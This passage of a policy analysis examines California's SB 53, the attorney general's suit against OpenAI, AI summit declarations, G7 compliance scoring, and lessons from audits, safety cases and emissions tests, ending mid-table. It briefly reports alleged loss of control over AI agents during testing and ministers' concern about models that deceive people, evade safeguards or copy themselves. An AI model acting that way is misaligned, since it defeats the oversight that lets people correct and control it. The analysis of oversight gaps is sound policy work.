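The most detailed defence of the law is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whose lead writer was Scott Singer. It starts from the dilemma that regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may allow serious harm to people. SB 53 is supposed to make the choice easier by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

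On this view, SB 53 should be judged as a starting point, not as California's final law on the subject. The Carnegie report calls it a "critical first step" and accepts that the state must strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law has already inspired versions in New York and Illinois, and the report argues that California's experience can inform federal policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes a strategy of starting with structured transparency and building the evidence needed for later regulation. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved.

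Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the Carnegie report, co-led the governor's expert group, and another of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These connections make the report better informed about the law but also give some of its contributors a stake in the approach.

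SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so the yearly review could leave out the problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

SB 53's "verify" provisions are also much weaker than its "trust" provisions. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, whistleblowers can go to the attorney general, and the attorney general can sue, but the law does not require any official to inspect a developer's systems or repeat its tests. In the first major incident after the law took effect, the evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and investigators OpenAI chose to admit. If legislators later widen the definition because of this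 incident, the evidence-first view will have been partly right about how rules develop, but the evidence will have come from a public embarrassment, with little contribution from the law's reporting system.

A better argument for SB 53 is that it makes a company's published promises enforceable. Suppose a developer promises in its plan that staff will continuously monitor every test of a model's hacking ability. Before 2026, leaving such a test unattended over a weekend would have broken only a voluntary promise. Now the developer could be fined, even if nothing went wrong during the test. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

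This part of the law fits the Hugging Face incident better than the reporting rule does. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. If OpenAI promised specific controls in its published plan and did not apply them, it may have violated SB 53 even though it had no duty to report the attack.

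Companies write the promises themselves, which weakens the argument. A developer can be fined for a lapse if it commits to continuous monitoring, but it runs little risk of a fine if it promises only "appropriate monitoring". A company can also rewrite its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only pressure from customers, competitors or the public pushes companies to be specific. The Legislature knew that disclosure would not be enough. It found in SB 53 that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law contains no general duty to take such care.

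Wiener defended SB 53 in July, telling KQED that he still thought it was strong but that the work was not finished. In September, he told Mission Local that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong. Both statements can be true, since a useful law can be weaker than the one its author wanted. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and campaigning on AI safety, so he had a political reason to emphasise both. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said that federal regulation would be better.

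### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In an early allegation of a violation, the watchdog group said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. By the August hearing, the law had been in force for seven months. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

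Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. It announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

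The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its monitoring and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The state still has to prove these allegations. If the figure is right, it shows that a developer can lose control of its agents many times without having to report it, because losing control of a model is not in itself a reportable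 incident.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another law. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups could not have sought SB 53's penalties themselves.

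The available remedies may help explain the state's choice. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, but SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaches its safety duties. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for such an order.

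## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments issued declarations at four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Unlike SB 53, which California's attorney general can enforce by suing companies that break it, the declarations are not binding. They are still a good test for drift because they come from one series of meetings and can be compared line by line.

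| Summit | Who signed | Severe risks named | What governments said they would do by a date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Catastrophic" harm, cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Try to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
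| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; the US and UK refused | None | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK, China and Russia | None | Nothing |

### From catastrophe to playbooks

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. China and the United States both signed it. The governments' commitments were much vaguer than their warning. They resolved to cooperate more, support a network of scientific research and build "risk-based policies" at home.

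The Seoul texts, collected in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are more specific. Ministers described models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and others that could escape oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They also recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of such models. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which these risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

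An ambition to develop proposals is much weaker than a duty to adopt a threshold. But this is the only clause in the four declarations in which governments set themselves a deadline for work on a safeguard, and anyone at the Paris summit could have asked to see the proposals.

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, contains no such proposals and does not mention thresholds. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", which include those AI companies made in Seoul. They agreed to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", but most of the statement is about access to AI, energy, jobs and development.

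Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so it refused partly because it considered the statement too weak.

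Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and it would have been hard to object to. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the copy that India's embassy in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The declaration mentions ten charters, platforms, playbooks and sets of principles, and the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" them. On security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

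### Whether this is drift

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration, which also omits "safety" and "harm". Counting words is a crude test, but reading the texts also shows that governments became more specific about severe risks between Bletchley and Seoul and then stopped naming them.

The main evidence for drift comes from Seoul. The Bletchley declaration changed no safeguard, so later texts could not retreat from one. But in Seoul, ministers said they would work towards thresholds for dangerous models, and by New Delhi governments were taking note of playbooks. The texts moved from planned work on the mechanism of risk to a list of artifacts, although the planned work was only an ambition, and governments could have continued it elsewhere without saying so in a declaration.

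One innocent explanation is that the summits changed their subject. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". A country with few data centres and unreliable electricity has good reason to care more about access to AI than about whether a frontier model can deceive its developer, and a declaration about access shouldn't be judged as if it were meant to address safety. Still, the Paris and New Delhi summits were successors to Bletchley, and the governments there chose to leave the earlier subject out.

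Another explanation is that a larger group of signatories can agree on less, because each of them can object to a sentence. This fits the growth from 28 countries to 87, but it can only be part of the explanation. The Bletchley signatories already included China, the United States, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and they agreed on the word "catastrophic". The change of American administration in January 2025 probably mattered too, but it doesn't fully explain the Paris statement, since 58 countries signed that without the United States and could have named any risks they chose.

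The G7, a group of seven rich democracies plus the EU, moved in the same direction. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 24 promises about AI at the group's 2018 summit, 21 of which dealt with risks. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, leaders made 47 promises in their statement on AI, and only eight recognised any risk. Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, describes this as a deliberate shift towards AI's rewards. Even in 2018, though, most of the promises concerned matters such as privacy, bias and retraining workers, not catastrophes. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) notes that the Kananaskis discussions mostly left out the governance of leading AI models, even though the G7 had earlier produced a voluntary code of conduct for the companies that build them.

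### How to check a declaration

Checking that a declaration exists takes seconds. Even counting the signatories is harder than it looks. Fortune reported 88 countries and organisations for New Delhi, the embassy's copy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, probably because some joined late. (New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year after the summit.)

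It is often impossible to check whether governments did what they said they would. At Bletchley, for example, Canada promised to "intensify and sustain" cooperation. It sent people to Seoul, which counts as cooperation, but holding two video calls a year instead of one would also have kept the promise. It is hard to think of anything short of complete withdrawal that would break it.

The G7 Research Group has tried to score promises like this since 1996. It doesn't cover the four AI summits, but it does cover the G7's own promises about AI, and its method shows what such checking can achieve. Each year its volunteers, many of them students, select about 20 promises and search public documents and news reports for what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts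 them to a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Converting the scores to percentages makes the results look better than many readers would expect. If every member only partly kept a promise, the score would be 50%. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) found that six of the eight members fully kept a promise to help small businesses adopt AI, while Japan and the United States partly kept it. The average of 0.75 becomes 88%, although a quarter of the members fell short. A promise to use AI in energy systems also scored 88%, and neither promise was about safety.

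### Full marks for fairness at work

At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to try to make AI promote "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scores compliance with this promise at 94%. Every member got full marks except France, which got a 0, the score for partial compliance.

To earn full marks, a member had to take at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or setting up a retraining programme. One to three strong actions earned partial marks, and so did several weak ones, such as attending meetings. The scoring did not require anyone to check whether work had become more equal, so a government could earn full marks for setting up four retraining programmes even if nobody completed them.

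The analysts also interpreted equal opportunities at work broadly. Their evidence for Canada includes grants to technology companies, one of which worked on monitoring avalanches with drones. Their evidence for the United States includes a diplomat's trip to Paraguay and a proposed rule that would have made AI developers report on their safety tests. They recorded President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI but still gave the United States full marks, reasoning that the repeal did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work. That is fair, but by the same standard the proposed safety rule shouldn't have counted as evidence either.

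A member can also get credit for things it would have done anyway. Canada, for example, had set aside money for AI in its 2024 budget before the leaders met in Apulia. To show that the promise made a difference, someone would have to compare what members did with what they had already planned, or with what similar countries outside the G7 did.

Kirton reports that G7 members' compliance with AI promises has averaged 92% since 2018 and concludes that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home". That average covers four of the 127 promises leaders had made on AI and, in 2025, quantum technology. One of the four concerned retraining workers, another sharing research and a third rallying partners around a "human centric approach". The result also depends on which promises are counted. Scott, in *G7 France*, gives a 74% average for 22 promises on a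 wider range of digital subjects, including AI, slightly below the average for all subjects.

A high score is more informative when the promise is specific. At the Apulia summit, the leaders promised to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year. All eight members got full marks, which is good evidence that they provided money. They also got full marks for their "unwavering commitment" to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, but that score shows only that governments kept supporting an outcome that had not happened.

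Specific promises are also easier to fail. The lowest score for Kananaskis, 31%, went to a promise to write a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. Governments could not keep that promise just by attending meetings about minerals. The Seoul ministers' plan for threshold proposals was similar, because it is fulfilled only if the proposals exist. Governments that expect someone to publish their scores have a reason to prefer vaguer promises, like the one about fairness at work.

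The scores can show when a government has changed course, as long as the promise is clear enough for the new policy to contradict it. The American score across all 20 Apulia promises, for example, fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% by May 2025, after the change of administration.

### What the summits built

Summits also give governments a deadline and an audience, and some used them to create lasting institutions. At Bletchley, the United States announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). The United Kingdom turned an existing government task force into a similar institute. In Seoul, governments agreed to form an international network of these institutes (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and South Korea pledged to create its own institute (Korea Economic Institute of America,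 *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Canada launched its institute in November 2024. The network first met a week later in San Francisco, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint test of AI models.

Rudolph and MacKellar list the Canadian institute, the network and the joint test as evidence that members had promoted fairness at work. These were among the most concrete steps on AI safety that G7 governments took that year, but they counted toward the score for the fairness promise.

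An institute can act on a danger that a declaration only mentions. If its staff find a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, they can tell the developer, who can fix the safeguard before releasing the model. Governments might have founded the institutes without any summit, since the British task force was already at work and Biden signed his executive order two days before Bletchley began. But the summits probably made it easier to get other countries to follow.

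Both original institutes changed their remits in 2025. In February, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to evaluate national security risks, including hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but also to act as industry's main contact in government and to resist foreign regulation it considered burdensome.

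These changes narrowed what the institutes cover, so they are less likely to help people such as job applicants rejected by a biased tool. But in the same year that governments stopped naming weapons and hacking in their joint statements, the two best-known institutes made these risks, which are among the most severe, their main focus.

The International AI Safety Report also came out of Bletchley. In it, about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The Seoul ministers hoped the first full edition would appear before the Paris summit, and it did, in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

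Like a declaration, the report is only a document, but experts decide what goes in it. Every signatory has to accept every sentence of a declaration, so an objection from one important government can remove a danger from the text. The report can still describe that danger and explain where experts disagree about it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report.

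## Audits, certificates and safety files in other industries

No count exists of the harm prevented by AI summit declarations, or by most model cards and safety frameworks. Older industries have better records of harm, such as pollution in a factory's waste water or deaths in a fire, so researchers can sometimes tell whether an audit, a certificate or a safety plan made anyone safer.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

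*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence. It describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three different seasons, samples the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and files the results in a standard format.

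Auditors needed state certification and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad readings risked losing the client.

Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, but lost the case.

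The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover honest work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
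- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Auditors in both groups had to measure the same pollutants and write the same kind of report, and some auditing firms worked in both groups at once.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range. A reading just under the limit is convenient for a dishonest auditor because it passes without attracting attention.

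Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard, compared with about 5% under the new system. The same auditing firms reported more truthfully for plants in the new system than for those in the old one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 60 milligrams per litre, an amount equal to twice the legal limit. Several very dirty plants under the old system added to the overall difference. Capping the most extreme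 readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little if their pollution was reported honestly.

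The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeat the readings might start colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

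In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. New York City's hiring law uses the same arrangement.

### A certificate in Karachi

Clothing companies have long relied on *social audits*, in which an outside firm checks a supplier's working conditions against a standard. Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, was certified under SA8000, a prestigious standard, on 20 August 2012. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. These dates come from *Q & A* (2012), a statement by Social Accountability International, the New York nonprofit that publishes the standard.

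*Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* (Pakistan Today) reported that two inspectors had approved the factory in nine areas, including health and safety, and that many of the dead were trapped behind locked exits. It also reported that the nonprofit got much of its money from corporations. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 as a certification based on auditing a company's policies, procedures and documentation.

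In 2020, a court in Karachi convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, so better wiring would not have prevented it. Usable exits would still have saved lives. *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, by the garment workers' advocacy network Clean Clothes Campaign, cites a computer simulation showing that safety faults kept workers from escaping in time.

RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, said the factory had met the standard when RINA audited it about two months before the fire, and that conditions had since changed. A former worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true if the factory was in order only while the auditors were there. But survivors also described barred windows, which are less likely to have been added between audits.

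KiK, a German retailer and the factory's main customer, said in a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an outside firm had already audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left". The last of these audits was in December 2011, nine months before the fire, when workers could not get out of the building.

After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as evidence that they had run the factory properly, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Edelman found something similar in American workplaces, where a grievance procedure could help an employer in court whether or not it worked. Campaigners argued in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the certificate had removed any incentive for the owners or KiK to make the factory safer. That is plausible, although KiK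 said it had placed its orders in good faith.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed at least 1,132 garment workers. *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023), from BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University, notes that the authorities had closed the building as unsafe the day before. Nobody enforced the closure, and managers with urgent orders to fill sent people in anyway.

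Before the collapse, unions had proposed an agreement to make factories in Bangladesh safer. WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017) reports that only two companies had signed it by then, and that Gap refused because the commitments would be binding. Public pressure after the collapse brought in many more companies. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, 40 brands and retailers initially signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with ten unions, and 220 had joined by July 2015.

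Engineers inspected each factory and listed the repairs it needed. Brands that signed the Accord had to stop buying from factories that refused to make the repairs, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. A factory owner who ignored a bad inspection therefore risked losing customers, whereas an owner with a social audit only needed to keep a certificate.

By November 2017, factories had repaired 80% of the faults found in their first inspections, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. It also reported that 94.8% of factories had removed lockable exits, the kind that trapped workers in Karachi. But the most expensive work was slow. The Daily Star's *82pc remediation complete* reported in early 2018 that factories had finished only 41% of the work on fire detection and prevention systems. NYU Stern (2017) found that structural repairs lagged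 behind electrical and fire repairs, although structural failure destroyed Rana Plaza. An average repair rate can therefore make a factory look safer than it is, because replacing a cable counts as much as strengthening a column.

The programme continues under a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council. The council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 faults as of 30 June 2026. Its inspectors had confirmed the repair of 81% of the faults, and factories reported repairing another 7%. The lowest rates, 52% and 55%, appear to be for fire suppression and fire alarm systems. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported that, more than a decade after the collapse, only 665 of 1,800 factories had completed all the repairs that inspectors first asked for.

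Follow-up inspections found more than 60,000 of the faults. Some were probably new, and the first inspectors may have missed others. A certificate based only on the first visit would not have covered them. The International Accord counts more than 76,000 inspection visits so far, or over 40 for each factory now in the programme.

The report's figures on boilers, which can explode, are the best evidence that the inspections affect the danger itself. Inspectors found critical defects in 641 boilers. Owners had repaired 51% of these, shut down 36% until they could be repaired, and shut down the other 13% permanently, so none was still running with a known critical defect. For boiler faults of all kinds, inspectors had confirmed only 13% of the repairs, compared with 73% when factories' own reports are included. Follow-up inspections began only in June 2025, so much of that gap may be a backlog.

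Evidence about deaths and injuries is weaker than evidence about repairs. Five years after the collapse, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights judged that safety had improved overall. But building collapses are rare, so several years without one would not prove much. A better test would compare deaths and injuries in the Accord's factories with those in similar factories outside it.

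Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2019) used six national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in other industries, as they explain in an article for VoxEU. A summary of their study, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, reports that working conditions improved after Rana Plaza. Women's wages rose at first, but by 2016 the reforms had reduced them by about 20%, apparently because employers passed some of the cost of better conditions on to workers. The study can't show how much the Accord's repairs reduced the danger, because it covers all the reforms of the period, including a higher minimum wage, and its measure of working conditions includes things like sick leave.

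### The Nimrod safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by Britain's military aircraft regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, explains that safety cases spread in Britain after a 1974 law replaced many detailed safety rules with general goals. North Sea oil companies had to write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators require safety cases, like other plans, because the operator knows the system better than any official does.

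On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

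The Nimrod Review's executive summary describes how three organisations produced the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open", including the one that later destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many remained. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. A team at the ministry then dealt with the remaining hazards and classified the fatal one as "tolerable". The process took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

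The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists errors that someone could have found by looking at the aircraft or its records:

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
| --- | --- |
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in this part of the aircraft | This part had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only when the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights, to supply extra air conditioning |
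| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. A mechanic who worked on the aircraft could probably have corrected most of the errors in it in an afternoon. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so the people writing the safety case assumed they were safe and treated the work as paperwork.

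The design flaws were decades old, so the safety case did not create the danger. The review also blames years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. But the safety case probably made the danger harder to see. Someone who read that the compartment had a fire suppression system had less reason to worry about a fire there. If the safety case had not mentioned such a system, that reader might have asked for one.

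Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable tools" in his 2017 speech. He recommended making them shorter, having the military write them instead of contractors, and giving a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety, but the military kept the old name. Its regulator acknowledges in the manual that safety cases are still, all too often, collections of evidence with no argument connecting them.

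Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble safety cases, so readers could check them for the same kinds of error, such as listing a safeguard that doesn't exist or omitting a use the writers didn't know about.

### Laws that require a plan

Nimrod is a single case, famous because it went wrong, so it can't show how well required plans usually work. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, studied just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. In the 1990s, 14 states required plants that used toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing the risk. Plants under these laws reduced their total toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to practise source reduction, which means producing less toxic waste in the first place. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found that pollution prevention programmes could reduce releases.

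These results are surprising because some of the laws, such as Massachusetts's, did not require plants to carry out their plans. One possible explanation is that toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of. A manager who has to list every use of a solvent may notice that the plant wastes a lot of it, and then use less without pressure from an inspector.

However, plants reported these releases to the Toxics Release Inventory themselves, and some of the decline may again come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. According to the working paper version of the other study, better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. The plans probably reduced pollution, but this evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment, where independent technicians took their own samples.

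The London Review of Books article describes a butcher whose legally required food-safety plan was false. Inspectors failed to notice this before an outbreak of food poisoning.

### When a document changed what people did

An accurate document usually changes conduct only if a bad result has consequences for someone who can fix the problem. The order to close Rana Plaza was correct, but factory managers ignored it. In Gujarat, better audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear a severe penalty. The Accord got many repairs done because a factory that refused could lose its customers.

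Auditors also need a reason to be honest, and the Gujarat reforms suggest that giving them one takes several changes at once. With higher fees alone, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. If the regulator had only repeated some of the readings, plants could still have hired the auditor with the most lenient reputation. A government that copies only one of the four changes should expect a smaller effect, or none.

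Visiting the site is not enough either, since auditors visited Ali Enterprises before certifying it. Visits help more if they are unannounced, as the repeat checks in Gujarat were, or if inspectors return until the repairs are done. Asking the people who use the system every day also helps, since workers in Karachi knew about the extinguishers and mechanics at the Nimrod base knew about the leaks.

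The American planning laws seem to be an exception, because they probably changed conduct with little outside checking. Little outside checking may be enough when a danger is also a regular expense, such as a wasted chemical that a company pays for every month. It is less likely to be enough for rare disasters, because an operator can go years without one, as the Nimrod fleet did, and take that record as proof that the paperwork is right.

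Repeat checks also require something that two people can measure the same way. The engineers in Gujarat could sample the same outlet as the auditors, for the same pollutants and with the same methods. If the two readings were far apart, the regulator could cut the auditor's pay without having to argue about what counts as pollution.

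## Indicators that stopped tracking the danger in other industries

A repeatable measurement may still be a poor guide to the danger. European laboratories tested cars under tightly controlled conditions to make the results comparable, but over time the results became a worse guide to how much fuel the cars burned on the road. Banks' estimates of their own risk and an oil refinery's injury rate also misled the people who relied on them. In all three cases, researchers or investigators could compare the number with the actual outcome: fuel burned, loans in default or an explosion.

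### Twenty minutes on rollers

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it, partly on the basis of a laboratory test. This test was the New European Driving Cycle until the EU began replacing it in 2017. The car ran on rollers for 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds that averaged 34 km/h over 11 kilometres. The rollers resisted the wheels to imitate the drag of air and tyres.

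In 2009, the EU began using the results to limit carbon dioxide emissions. Each carmaker had to keep the average for its new cars below a target or pay a penalty. The industry-wide target was 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, and carmakers met it two years early.

Carmakers lowered measured fuel use partly by preparing cars for the test. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) lists some of the known methods, including adjusting the brakes, choosing the tyres and their pressure, and disabling the alternator, which charges the battery. Carmakers also supplied the figures used to set the rollers' resistance, and independent testers measured higher values. Air conditioning stayed off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still saved more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving.

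The rules permitted much of this. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites one estimate that the resistance figures accounted for more than a third of the difference between official and real emissions. Another estimate attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory.

### The gap, year by year

Tietge and colleagues wrote for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that has tracked the difference between cars' official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions since 2012. One of its main sources is Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record how much fuel they buy and how far they drive. The auditors published the ICCT's estimates for new cars in the EU, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The gap is the difference between the real-world and official figures, divided by the official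 figure.

| Year | Official | On the road | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 182 | 9% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 181 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 183 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 181 | 14% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
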